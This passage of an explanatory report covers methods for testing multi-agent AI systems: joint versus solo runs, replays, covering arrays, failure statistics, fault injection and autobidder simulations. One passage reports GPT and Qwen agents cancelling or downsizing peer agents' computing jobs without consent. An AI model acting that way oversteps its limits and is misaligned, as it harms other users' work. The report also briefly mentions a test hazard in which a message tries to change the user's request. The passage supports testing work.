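Teams did at least as well without messages as with them for every model except GPT-5.6-terra, which did 3 points worse. On the episodes run both ways, Opus 5 succeeded with 81.0% of patients without messages and 69.5% with them, and Qwen3.8-max succeeded with 80.9% and 76.5%. Agents without messages could still read shared patient notes and the calendar. Paliskara and colleagues do not establish why messages hurt, but sending one ended the sender's turn, which may have delayed bookings. They ran only five episodes per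 scenario without messages.

The best fix was to instruct each agent to use a routine patient's slot if necessary, act on facts that come from another caller, and book before ending the call. With these instructions, Opus 5 rose to 95.3% and Sonnet 5 rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, well above the Sonnet 5 coordinator's 74.2%. But the coordinator never received these instructions, so nobody knows whether it would have improved as much. The researchers had also screened the scenarios for ones that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle, which probably widened the original gap somewhat.

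In the fourth environment, personal assistants could check out before reading one another's messages. Telling the agents not to check out early or change one another's items raised the share of requests honored from 44% to 58% for Opus 5, still far below the coordinator's 88%. The researchers also reran failed episodes with a software check that blocked checkout while messages were unread, and 73.1% of Opus 5's and 62.3% of Sonnet 5's succeeded.

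But when the same failed episodes were rerun with no change, 45.5% and 30.3% succeeded. The check therefore raised the success rate by only about 28 percentage points with Opus 5 and 32 with Sonnet 5. Letting only a lead check out did no better than an unchanged rerun. If a developer changes something and a failed episode then succeeds on a single rerun, the success may be due to chance.

### Groups that miss what one agent would see

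In a hidden-profile task, each member of a group knows something important that the others don't. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All of them know the same three facts in favor of Ann, and each also knows a different fact in favor of Bea. If the facts carry equal weight, each agent on its own should favor Ann, because it knows three facts for her and only one for Bea. Together they have four facts for Bea and three for Ann, so they should choose Bea.

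In August 2026, Anthropic ran tasks like this with groups of four agents, which discussed two options in a hiring, investment or property decision and then voted. Each model had 400 episodes. The better option won a majority about 85% of the time in groups running Claude Mythos 5, but only 17–36% of the time in groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

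Random voting would produce scores about this low, with at least three of the four agents choosing the better option in 5 of 16 cases (31%). Weak reasoning about the facts can't explain the low scores, because one agent could solve the tasks almost perfectly.

The experiment doesn't show whether the agents didn't mention their facts or mentioned them and were ignored. A developer could find out by checking whether each decisive fact came up in the discussion and, when it did, how the other agents voted.

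*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses another hidden-profile benchmark, HiddenBench. A single agent must be able to solve each task when given all the facts, and agents must seldom choose correctly before they talk. The second requirement is a useful addition because, without it, a group could succeed without sharing anything.

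People have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that human groups spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member knows. Groups whose information was divided this way were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

### Two programmers and one codebase

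*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of comparison in programming. Each of its 652 tasks gave each of two agents a different feature to add to the same open-source program. The features were compatible, but building them usually meant changing overlapping code. The agents worked in separate copies of the program and could message each other. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features.

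Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The paper calls the single-agent setup "Solo", but it is a coordinator baseline because one agent does all the group's work. A solo control would have each agent build only its own feature.

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not significantly improve success. In one failed task, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes another exchange, in which one agent warned that adding its part of a section to the partner's branch would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that part.

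Separate workspaces may also explain part of the gap between one agent and two. A lone agent could see and run all its code, while neither member of a pair could see the other's edits before the merge. To measure the effect of separate workspaces, a developer could have one agent build the features in two separate copies of the codebase and then merge them.

In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent also added a feature that had to pass, some of this drop would occur without any interaction. If features succeeded independently, a 68.6% success rate with two agents would imply about 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination got harder.

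The results with GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 may not apply to newer models. *CooperAgents* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in June. A team with separate workspaces and a shared scratchpad completed 6 of 10 pairs of features, while a single agent completed 3. Ten pairs are too few to show that teams now do better, but developers should measure the gap again for each new model.

### Would a better solo test be enough?

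Many of these failures look like defects in individual agents, so a better solo test might catch them. The clinic results support this view. Opus 5's agents often had all the facts and still didn't book the patient, and instructions to each agent prevented most of the failures. A tester needs only one agent and a late message to expose an assistant that stops working too early. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed programming tasks and attributed 32% to agents that did not do what they had promised, which a tester could also look for in a single agent.

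Anthropic has run a solo test of this kind. One agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar. As Anthropic raised that rate, Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

A solo test helps less when neither agent has a defect. Both ways of writing maze positions work, and no test of one agent can reveal which way its next partner will use. The failure can also depend on the number of agents. If agents tend to leave decisions to others, a team of four may still get its work done, but a team of sixteen may do almost nothing.

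Testers can make solo tests more realistic by surrounding the agent with fixed partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) uses a "background population" of such partners to test agents that learn by trial and error. The agents under test are sometimes the majority and sometimes visitors that have to pick up the others' conventions.

Two agents can both pass tests with a good set of partners and still be unsafe together. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with points on a plane. Suppose two points are compatible if they are at most one metre apart, and a regulator publishes one reference point. One developer puts a point a metre to its left, and another puts one a metre to its right. Both points pass, but they are two metres apart and so incompatible with each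 other.

Adding reference points makes the test harder to pass, but more points are then certain to be compatible with every other point that passes. The same holds for agents in general, so a varied set of test partners is more useful than a single typical one. Some risk remains unless the set is varied enough to rule out every clash among the agents that pass.

The objection is therefore right about many individual failures, but joint tests are still needed because somebody usually has to see the agents fail together before they know which solo test to write. Early checkout is also still an interaction failure even if the best fix is to change each assistant, since an assistant ordering alone has no messages from other agents to miss.

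### Replaying the partners

A replay test can show whether a failure from a joint run will fit into a cheaper single-agent test. It takes four steps:

1. Restore a saved state from shortly before the failure.
2. Run all the agents live from that state many times, and count how often they fail.
3. Repeat this with only one agent live, while the others' messages and actions come from the recording.
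4. Compare the two failure rates, then do the same for each of the other agents.

The developer picked this episode because it failed, so live reruns are essential for estimating how often the group usually fails. Suppose the group fails in 55% of live reruns. If the agent also fails in about 55% of reruns with recorded partners, the failure has persisted, even though almost half of those reruns succeed. If the agent fails in only 5% of them, the failure has mostly disappeared. Detecting a smaller difference takes more runs.

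Reading the transcript can't replace these runs. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out that a reader who labels a finished transcript can't distinguish the cause of a failure from what merely happened alongside it. They argue that a claim about the cause needs a run in which only the supposed cause changes.

If the failure persists, the developer can keep the recording as a single-agent test and rerun it for every new version. This can save many tokens, since running each MAMUBench scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents that talk to each other takes about 3.4 billion.

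A failure that persists in a replay may still have depended on the partners' reactions, however. If a tester replayed bordeebook's prices for the fly book, profnath's program would follow them into the millions again, because the recording already contains the results of the feedback between the two sellers. To see whether the feedback matters, the tester would have to hold bordeebook's price steady, which would stop the spiral. The replay would still be a good test of whether a price cap in profnath's program works.

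If the failure disappears, it may depend on each agent adapting to what the other has just done, in which case the developer has to keep testing the agents together. But the failure can also disappear because the saved state was incomplete.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states in an environment where tools failed at random. Copies of the same state behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference. The final grades had matched throughout, so a tester who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem.

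These runs used a fixed program to choose the actions. A language model on a provider's servers may give different answers even from an identical state, in which case the developer can only compare failure rates over many runs.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reproduced 42 with the original settings and 68 when they reset the random numbers before every step. Most mismatches were only in printed text. In one case, two reconstructions passed every check, yet the same password-reset request then left different data in each. A replay that matches the original up to the failure may therefore diverge afterwards.

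### When the recording stops making sense

The recorded partners respond to what the agent did in the original run. If an assistant originally asked a colleague's agent about allergies but asks about price in the replay, the recording still answers the question about allergies. Recorded actions can also go wrong this way, such as when a partner books an appointment that the live agent has already taken.

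Even a small chance of departing from the original run at each turn adds up quickly. An agent with a 90% chance of staying close at each turn has only about a 35% chance of staying close for ten turns.

Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem when they test a car among recorded traffic, because the recorded drivers won't brake for it. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced the nuPlan driving benchmark, says that such a simulation quickly diverges if the car behaves differently from the recording.

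In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared recorded traffic with traffic that reacts. Tests with recorded traffic produced more collisions overall but undercounted those the tested car caused. A replay can therefore both produce false alarms and hide real faults. For language-model agents, a failure that appears only after the agent has departed from the recording should not count as persisting, because the partners' recorded replies no longer fit what the agent does and may have caused the failure.

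In *AETHER*, each recorded car follows its original path until something blocks it, then brakes. The simulator also flags when the tested car has strayed too far from the recording for its simulated sensors to be reliable. A developer of language-model agents could similarly mark the first turn where the live agent departs materially from the recording, and replace the recorded partners with live ones from that turn on.

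Switching models at different turns can also help locate where a failure begins. Davidson and colleagues kept the first two, four, six or eight turns of a maze conversation, then had a stronger or weaker model finish it. Having the stronger model lead the opening closed much of the collaboration gap, so many of those failures probably began in the first few messages. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) automates a more precise version for single agents. It reruns one step of a recorded run many times and measures how much the outcomes shift. So far Shah has validated it only on synthetic examples with known causes.

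## Choosing which groups and conditions to test, and how many runs

A replay test needs a failure to start from. To find one, a developer has to decide which agents to run together, under what conditions and how many times. There are far too many combinations to test them all.

### Covering the combinations

Twelve agents can form 66 pairs, 220 groups of three and 495 groups of four. Suppose the developer wants to test every group of four under three levels of load and three message delays, with the agents running on the same model or on different ones, and with empty or full memories. Each group then has 36 combinations of settings, which makes 17,820 tests. Running 20 ten-minute episodes of each test would take almost seven years in one sandbox. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing* describes comprehensive testing as infeasible beyond small numbers of agents.

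A group of four contains six pairs, so a few well-chosen groups can bring every pair together. For example, 12 agents can be numbered like the hours on a clock, with agents 12, 1, 4 and 6 as the first group. Each new group moves every member on by an hour, so the second is 1, 2, 5 and 7. After 12 groups, every pair has met at least once. But these groups contain only 48 of the 220 possible sets of three, so they could easily miss a failure that needs three particular agents, like the three-way escalation in Richardson's model.

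A covering array does the same job for settings. It is a list of tests in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. Nine tests are enough for the 36 combinations above:

| Test | Load | Message delay | Models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | None | Same | Empty |
| 2 | Light | 1 minute | Mixed | Empty |
| 3 | Light | 10 minutes | Same | Full |
| 4 | Normal | None | Mixed | Full |
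| 5 | Normal | 1 minute | Mixed | Empty |
| 6 | Normal | 10 minutes | Same | Full |
| 7 | Heavy | None | Same | Empty |
| 8 | Heavy | 1 minute | Same | Full |
| 9 | Heavy | 10 minutes | Mixed | Empty |

The savings are larger for bigger problems. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings, according to the US standards agency NIST, which distributes free software for building these arrays. It grows much faster with the number of values each setting can take, so NIST advises keeping that number below about ten. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) describes a test suite for video decoders that had 1,000,182 units. A covering array plus two extra tests achieved better coverage with 13,712 units.

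The case for testing only pairs of settings rests on NIST's finding that one or two settings cause most software failures. NIST knows of no failure that needed more than six. The nine tests above never combine heavy load, no delay and mixed models, so they would miss a failure that needs all three. Covering every set of three settings would take 18 tests.

It isn't clear how well this evidence carries over to agents. Ordinary software usually fails every time the wrong settings coincide, but a group of agents might fail in only three runs out of ten. A tester who ran each row once would probably miss that failure even though the array included the combination that causes it.

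Testing conditions separately and together can show whether a failure occurs only when they are combined. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave single agents tasks in simulated apps and added four hazards, first separately and then all together. One hazard was a message in which someone else tries to change the user's request. With all four present, the average pass rate across 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Lia and Dipta attributed a type of failure to an interaction between hazards if it appeared in the combined run but in none of the matching runs with one hazard. A single attempt per condition can't rule out chance, so testers using this method should repeat each run.

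### Sampling the groups that will meet in use

A covering array tests rare combinations about as often as common ones. Testers can instead sample groups and conditions at the frequencies the developer expects in use, so that the share of failed episodes estimates the failure rate users will see. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists this match between test and deployment as a condition for any claim about behavior after release.

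Sampling this way can easily miss rare groups. A pair of agents that accounts for 1% of meetings has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 sampled episodes, so the test could miss a failure that happens every time the pair meets. The expected frequencies may also be wrong, especially for a new product.

Testers also have to choose between copies of one model and mixed groups. Copies are convenient, and they can expose what Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models share a weakness and fail on the same input. But copies may never treat each other the way a different model would. When agents shared a computing budget in experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or downsized their peers' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Testing a team of only Opus 5 agents therefore can't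 show how Opus 5 reacts when a peer cancels its job.

Three models can fill a four-agent group in 15 different mixes, only three of which consist of copies of a single model. A developer who can't test all 15 could start with those three, then replace one agent in each with a different model.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of episodes, the chance that n independent episodes all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs this to be 5% or less:

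n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a failure rate of 1%, the exact answer is 299 episodes. The same formula gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a run of tests with no failures:

| Episodes, all without failure | Failure rates still open |
|---|---|
| 20 | Up to about 14% |
| 59 | Up to about 5% |
| 299 | Up to about 1% |
| 2,995 | Up to about 0.1% |

Twenty runs is a common choice. Paliskara and colleagues usually ran 20, and Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each multi-agent system in *MAESTRO* at least 20 times. Twenty runs are enough to measure common failures but not to rule out fairly frequent ones. After 20 runs without a failure, the Wilson interval, a standard two-sided method, still includes failure rates up to about 16%.

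Showing that a fix has halved the rate of a rare failure takes even more runs. Suppose the rate was 1% and the developer hopes it is now 0.5%. By Kaur's calculation, 138 trials without a failure favor the lower rate by only two to one, and it takes 458 to favor it by ten to one.

Pooling results across conditions can hide a condition with a high failure rate. If each of the nine tests in the table above has 33 episodes without a failure, the 297 episodes are enough to claim that the overall failure rate is at most about 1%. The rate in any single condition could still be as high as about 9%.

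### What counts as one run

These formulas need independent trials, and agents in the same episode are not independent. In a deadlock among 16 agents, for example, all 16 fail at once. Twenty episodes without a failure, with 16 agents each, give 320 failure-free agent records, and a tester who counted those records as trials would put the limit at 0.9% instead of 14%. Even if outcomes within an episode had a correlation of only 0.5, the 320 records would carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. The episode is therefore the unit to count. Each episode also needs to start from a fresh state, because agents that remember the previous run can carry a failure into the next one.

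Developers do not always report results in comparable units. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines published results at or near zero. One came from repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks that the model had 30 attempts to solve. If a developer reports 0% without the number of trials, there may still have been failures, because the figure may have been rounded.

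The length of each episode also matters. When a drug trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how many patients took part and for how long. If a failure is equally likely at any minute, 300 ten-minute episodes are as informative as one 50-hour run. But if the failure takes six hours to build up, the short episodes can never show it. The Amazon sellers' loop, starting from $35, would have reached only $57 after two rounds, a price unlikely to cause alarm.

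To choose a run length, the developer can estimate how long each loop takes and allow enough repetitions to make growth obvious. Starting closer to the failure, for example with prices already high or memories already full, can save time. Speeding up the simulated clock is riskier because the model still takes just as long to reply. Each reply therefore arrives later in simulated time, and the added delay may itself cause a failure.

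### Searching for failures

When failures are rare, most randomly chosen runs don't produce one. A directed search uses the result of each run to choose the next. Kidney and Denzinger's 2006 paper *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS* used an evolutionary search to look for unwanted group behavior in rescue robots that students had programmed for a simulated earthquake. Two of the students' robots shared the simulation with two tester agents, which followed lists of 50 actions.

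The search kept seven pairs of lists at a time and scored each pair by how few survivors the student agents rescued. It then made new lists by splicing good ones together or changing individual actions, often those just before the students scored a point, and dropped the worst. Ten generations took about five hours.

In one small world, the student agents scored 8 points alone, 6 next to a copy of their own team and 1 next to the evolved testers. When a tester came near, the students sometimes didn't try to dig out survivors they could have rescued alone. Eventually they stopped acting, though they still had time and energy left. Little of this behavior had appeared in the test with copies.

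The evolved testers may have behaved in ways that no real partner would. Adaptive stress testing addresses this by searching for the most likely route to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. It earned a large reward for a near-collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If a run ended without a near-collision, the search lost points based on how far apart the aircraft were when they missed.

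At every step, the search also added the logarithm of the probability of what the pilots had just done to the route's score. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among the routes that end in a near-collision, the most likely one scores highest. The method only needs control over the simulator's random numbers, not access to the inside of the tested system.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters in the same computing time. One of the failures requires three aircraft. Each pair exchanges messages to decide which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the other two go around it. In rare cases all three receive conflicting messages, so none of them gets out of the way.

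Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside the older system it was meant to replace, and rewarded the search when it found encounters where only one system failed. A developer could use similar scoring to look for tasks on which agents fail together but succeed in matched solo runs. This would stop the search from wasting time on tasks that are too hard for the agents even when they work alone.

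Language models can now propose the scenarios. In *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a multi-agent program's source code and writes down what each agent should do and which exchanges are possible. The tool then varies the user's request, the agents' descriptions and the starting order, favoring variations that lead to new behavior. One agent looks for failures in the logs, and another checks its findings.

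In 16 open-source programs, FLARE found 61 failures specific to multi-agent systems, while the older tools found between two and six crashes. In a program that made short videos, the agent in charge was supposed to produce the video and then end the job. But the turn-taking rule did not allow any agent to speak twice in a row, so the agents looped. FLARE can miss a failure if the model, which also writes the requirements, leaves one out, as happened with the telephone features.

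A search can find failures much more often than they occur at random, so its success rate doesn't measure the failure rate. Lee and colleagues' search tried up to 2,000 variations of each two-aircraft encounter, kept the best, and found a failure in 18% of encounters. When other researchers simulated about six million encounters at random with a later prototype, the failure rate was about 0.02%, roughly a thousand times lower. A search that finds no failure doesn't prove the system is safe, because failures may exist where it didn't look.

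*Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a study of how to choose tests for agents on a limited budget, treats estimating a success rate and finding failures early as separate goals. Once a developer has found a failure, they can estimate how often it will occur in use by rerunning the same conditions and estimating how common those conditions will be. If the group fails in 12 of 20 reruns and the conditions arise once in 2,000 episodes, this failure will occur in about 0.03% of episodes. The overall failure rate may be higher because other conditions may also cause failures.

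### Injecting faults and controlling the order

Some failures appear only after something else goes wrong. In fault injection, the tester causes that first problem deliberately, for instance by delaying or dropping a message, returning a wrong result from a tool, or stopping an agent partway through its task.

A particularly useful fault to test is an error message that doesn't reveal whether an action succeeded. An agent may repeat the action without checking and do it twice, or give up and leave it undone. When Lia and Dipta tested single agents with this fault alone, the weaker models failed 34% of the tasks they had previously passed. In a group, one agent's mistake could also affect others, since a duplicate booking might take the last slot another agent needed.

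The clinic experiments by Paliskara and colleagues accidentally showed the harm a stopped agent can do. Their software retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row, which happened in 118 of the 120 episodes in which GPT-5.6-terra agents worked without messages. No call went unanswered in scenarios where one call contained all the facts, but in those with scattered facts, 75 calls went to agents that had already stopped. These included calls about at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment in time.

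A stopped agent does harm only if another agent still needs a message or result from it. The tester should record whether each fault reached an agent that depended on what was missing, and count separately the runs in which it did not. The tester should also introduce the same fault in the solo control, because otherwise a failure to cope with a broken tool could look like an interaction failure.

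The order in which agents act can matter as much as a fault. Four agents that each take two actions can act in 2,520 possible orders. Ma and colleagues compared repeated runs of 12 systems and found that the set of agents that contacted one another was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.86 out of 1. The order of those contacts was less stable, at 0.65. In a travel-planning system with a fixed turn order, both scores were exactly 1.

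Fixing the order in which agents act makes a run easier to repeat but limits the test to one order out of many. It is better to let the order vary in most runs and force a specific order where the system's design suggests a problem. In the website example, the tester could pause the repair agent just after it takes the deployment lock, wait until the scaling agent has reserved the last server, and then let both continue. One run might then reveal this rare deadlock, but it wouldn't show how often the deadlock happens.

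### A test plan for 1,000 episodes

Suppose a company has 12 agents that share a calendar, a budget and some servers, and usually work in groups of four. It can run up to 1,000 one-hour episodes.

| Purpose | Episodes | How to spend them |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 216 | The 12 groups from the clock, under each of the nine tests, twice |
| Search | 200 | Variations on the runs that came closest to failing |
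| Faults and forced orders | 84 | Four faults in each of the three riskiest groups, seven times |
| Reruns and controls | 200 | Held back until something fails |
| Expected use | 300 | Groups and settings drawn at their expected frequencies |

The coverage runs come first and put every pair of agents together under every pair of settings. Each of the nine tests gets 24 episodes, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once if it occurs in at least 12% of episodes.

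Suppose two episodes fail, both in test 9, with heavy load and a ten-minute delay. The developer uses 40 of the reserved episodes to rerun the same groups under the same settings, and another 40 for solo controls, each of which runs the four agents one at a time and fails if any of them does. If 10 of the 40 joint reruns fail and none of the controls do, the difference is far too large to attribute to chance. The developer runs another 80 episodes, half without the delay and half with a lighter load, to find out whether the failure requires both the heavy load and the delay. That leaves 40 episodes to check a fix.

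The company runs the search and the fault tests next. It runs the sample of expected use last, after all the fixes, because clean runs of an earlier version would be weak evidence about the version that users will get. If none of the 300 episodes fails, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such hour-long episodes will fail, as long as its forecast of the mix is right.

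With one failure in 300 episodes, the company can't rule out failure rates up to about 1.6%. It could still support the 1% claim with no more than one failure in 473 episodes, but it has to choose that number in advance. If it plans for 300 episodes and adds 173 only because one failed, a system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 7.5% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

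## Simulating automated bidders in ad auctions

A thousand one-hour runs of real agents would be expensive for most developers. Simulating each agent with a short rule costs far less, so a developer can try hundreds of starting points and very long runs. Ad auctions are a good example because their rules fit in a few lines, and one early auction has records of real bids to compare with the theory.

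### A bidding war worked by hand

Search engines auction the ad slots beside their results. In the version the company Overture introduced in 1997, each advertiser bid a price per click, the highest bidder got the top slot, and every advertiser paid its own bid. Advertisers could change their bids at any time.

*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) uses a small example to explain why this was unstable. The top slot brings 200 clicks an hour and the second slot brings 100. Advertisers A, B and C value a click at $10, $4 and $2. C bids $2.00, B bids $2.01 to be sure of a slot, and A bids $2.02 for the top one.

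At $2.01, the second slot gives B a profit of 100 × (4 − 2.01) = $199 an hour. The top slot at a bid of b would give it 200 × (4 − b), which is more than $199 if b is at most $3.00. So B bids $2.03, A bids $2.04, and they climb a cent at a time until A bids $3.00. B would have to bid $3.01 to retake the top slot and would make only $198, so it drops back to $2.01. A then drops to $2.02, and the climb restarts.

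Each rule would pass if tested alone. Against a fixed bid of $2.01, A's program would bid $2.02 and stay there. Against each other, the two programs change their bids 100 times per cycle and never stop. A values clicks the most but holds the top slot only about half the time, which cuts the total value of the clicks from $2,400 an hour to about $2,100. The search engine earns about $750 an hour on average.

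The result depends on how quickly each bidder can change its bid. If A uses a fast program while B changes its bid by hand once a day, B gains nothing by bidding above $2.01, because A will outbid it almost at once. The search engine then earns only about $605 an hour. A simulation in which all agents act equally often would not show this effect.

In February 2002, Google introduced an auction in which each advertiser pays the next-highest bid instead of its own, and Overture later switched to similar rules. If A, B and C bid their full values under these rules, A pays $4 a click and B pays $2, for a total of $1,000 an hour. None of them can gain by changing its bid.

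### What Overture's records showed

The cycle also occurred in practice. In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) analyzed every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003. Some advertisers used software that raised their bids a cent at a time to gain a higher position, and lowered them when it could do so without losing a position. For one keyword, the bids over 14 hours formed a sawtooth of slow climbs and sudden drops, and this pattern continued for a week. Edelman and Ostrovsky found it for most keywords, most of the time.

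The cycles' cost to Overture is less clear. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what it would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which each advertiser pays for the loss its presence causes the others, so its best strategy is to bid its true value. Revenue would have been 7–9% higher on popular keywords, with ten or more bidders on average, but 24–34% lower across all keywords.

Edelman and Ostrovsky consider the popular keywords more relevant because the number of bidders was growing. They also used each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value, which probably makes the estimates too low. But they compare against an entirely different auction, so the comparison can't isolate the cost of the cycles.

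The top ad still changed often after Google and Yahoo, which had bought Overture, had both adopted second-price rules. In spring 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten keywords about every seven minutes. The median time an advertiser held the top slot was 14 minutes on both search engines. The researchers suspected bidding wars, but they had no bids from this period and couldn't rule out technical causes.

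### How an autobidder chooses its bids

Many advertisers now leave the bidding to an autobidder. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024) describe the main types in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*. One tries to get the most clicks within a daily budget, and another tries to get the most sales while keeping the average cost per sale below a target.

In the simplest model, each ad slot has its own second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The autobidder estimates the slot's value, meaning the most it could pay if each purchase had to meet the target on its own. With a target of $2 per sale, a click with a 10% chance of leading to a sale is worth 20 cents. The autobidder bids this value times its bid multiplier, which is the same for every slot.

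A multiplier above 1 can make sense because the target applies only to the average. Suppose two slots are each worth $6 to an advertiser, and the best rival bids are $3 and $8. With a multiplier of 1, the autobidder bids $6 for each and wins only the first. With a multiplier of 1.4, it bids $8.40, wins both, and pays $11 for slots worth $12.

After each round, the autobidder updates its multiplier:

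new multiplier = old multiplier + η × (value won − amount paid)

The autobidder can bid higher if the slots it won were worth more than they cost, and it bids lower if they were worth less. The step size η determines how strongly it reacts. An autobidder with a budget can use a similar rule that compares planned with actual spending.

A simulation repeats this for all the autobidders at once. It takes their multipliers, works out who wins each slot and at what price, updates every multiplier and records the results.

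### Two bidders settle, but three may not

Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, studied this rule with steps so small that the multipliers change continuously. In their first example, bidder 1 values two slots at 2 and 1, and bidder 2 values them at 1 and 2. As long as each wins its favorite slot, it pays the other's bid, so the multipliers m₁ and m₂ change at these rates:

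dm₁/dt = 2 − m₂

dm₂/dt = 2 − m₁

If both multipliers start at 1.5, they rise together to 2 and stay there. But if one starts slightly higher, the gap between them grows at a rate equal to its own size, as subtracting the second equation from the first shows. The bidder with the higher multiplier makes its rival's slot more expensive, so the rival bids less, which makes the first bidder's slot cheaper.

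The leader's multiplier ends at about 2 and the other bidder's at 1. The leader can then buy both slots, paying 3 for slots worth 3 to it, while the other bidder gets nothing. The system has two stable outcomes, and the starting point determines which advertiser gets both slots. A tester who started both bidders at the same multiplier, an obvious default, would see only the balanced outcome, even though the slightest difference between the bidders would move the system away from it.

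Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two bidders' multipliers always settle, provided that the bidders' values vary smoothly and the multipliers don't grow without limit. With three bidders, the multipliers may not settle. Suppose each bidder values its favorite slot at 2 and the next bidder's favorite at 1, with bidder 1 coming after bidder 3. If bidder 1 raises its multiplier, bidder 2's slot becomes more expensive, so bidder 2 lowers its multiplier. Bidder 3's slot then becomes cheaper, so bidder 3 raises its multiplier, which makes bidder 1's slot more expensive. Bidder 1 then has to lower its multiplier, and the cycle repeats with each raise and cut reversed.

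In simulations where the values varied a little, three randomly chosen starting points all led to the same endless cycle.

A developer could have predicted this difference by counting the minus signs on a map of the design, where each minus sign marks a bidder pushing the next one's multiplier down. A ring of two has two minus signs, so it reinforces any gap. A ring of three has three, so it corrects any gap, but each bidder takes time to adjust and the corrections overshoot. Longer rings fit the same pattern, with four bidders settling into one of two outcomes, in which high and low multipliers alternate around the ring, and five bidders cycling.

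This kind of inspection doesn't work for every market. Paes Leme and colleagues also built groups of bidders that act as logic gates, with a high multiplier representing "true" and a low one "false". Bidders can therefore imitate any logic circuit, and the market has a stable point only if all the circuit's conditions can be true together. Checking this is known to be hard for large circuits. In a ring of three gates that each reverse their input, no combination of values satisfies all three, and the simulated bidders for that circuit never settled.

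Changing the price rule can help the bids settle. In one system of two linked rings of three, they settled once winners paid about 15% of their own bid plus 85% of the second-highest. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that if winners pay their whole bid, all the multipliers converge to 1 in any market with smoothly varying values.

This result is consistent with Overture's experience because the bidders follow different rules. Overture's bidding programs looked for the lowest bid that would keep a position. The autobidders in this model apply one multiplier to everything and never lower a bid in response to a particular rival. This may not be the best strategy when winners pay their own bids, so advertisers would have a reason to abandon it. A developer therefore can't judge stability from the auction rules alone and has to simulate the bidding rules that agents will use.

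### Chaos and its assumptions

*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows in two ways that autobidders can be chaotic. Unlike a regular cycle, chaos makes long-range forecasts useless.

The first result again treats change as continuous. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that a market of autobidders can imitate a broad class of other systems, matching their rates of change as closely as desired. The class includes Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit known for behaving chaotically. Small errors in the rates can alter long-run behavior, so the proof doesn't by itself establish that a market imitating the circuit is chaotic.

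The evidence for that is numerical. In a simulation of the imitation, the gap between two nearly identical runs doubled about every five time units on average. A key geometric condition from an earlier proof of chaos in Chua's circuit also appeared to hold, but Anagnostides and colleagues did not repeat that proof's rigorous error bounds.

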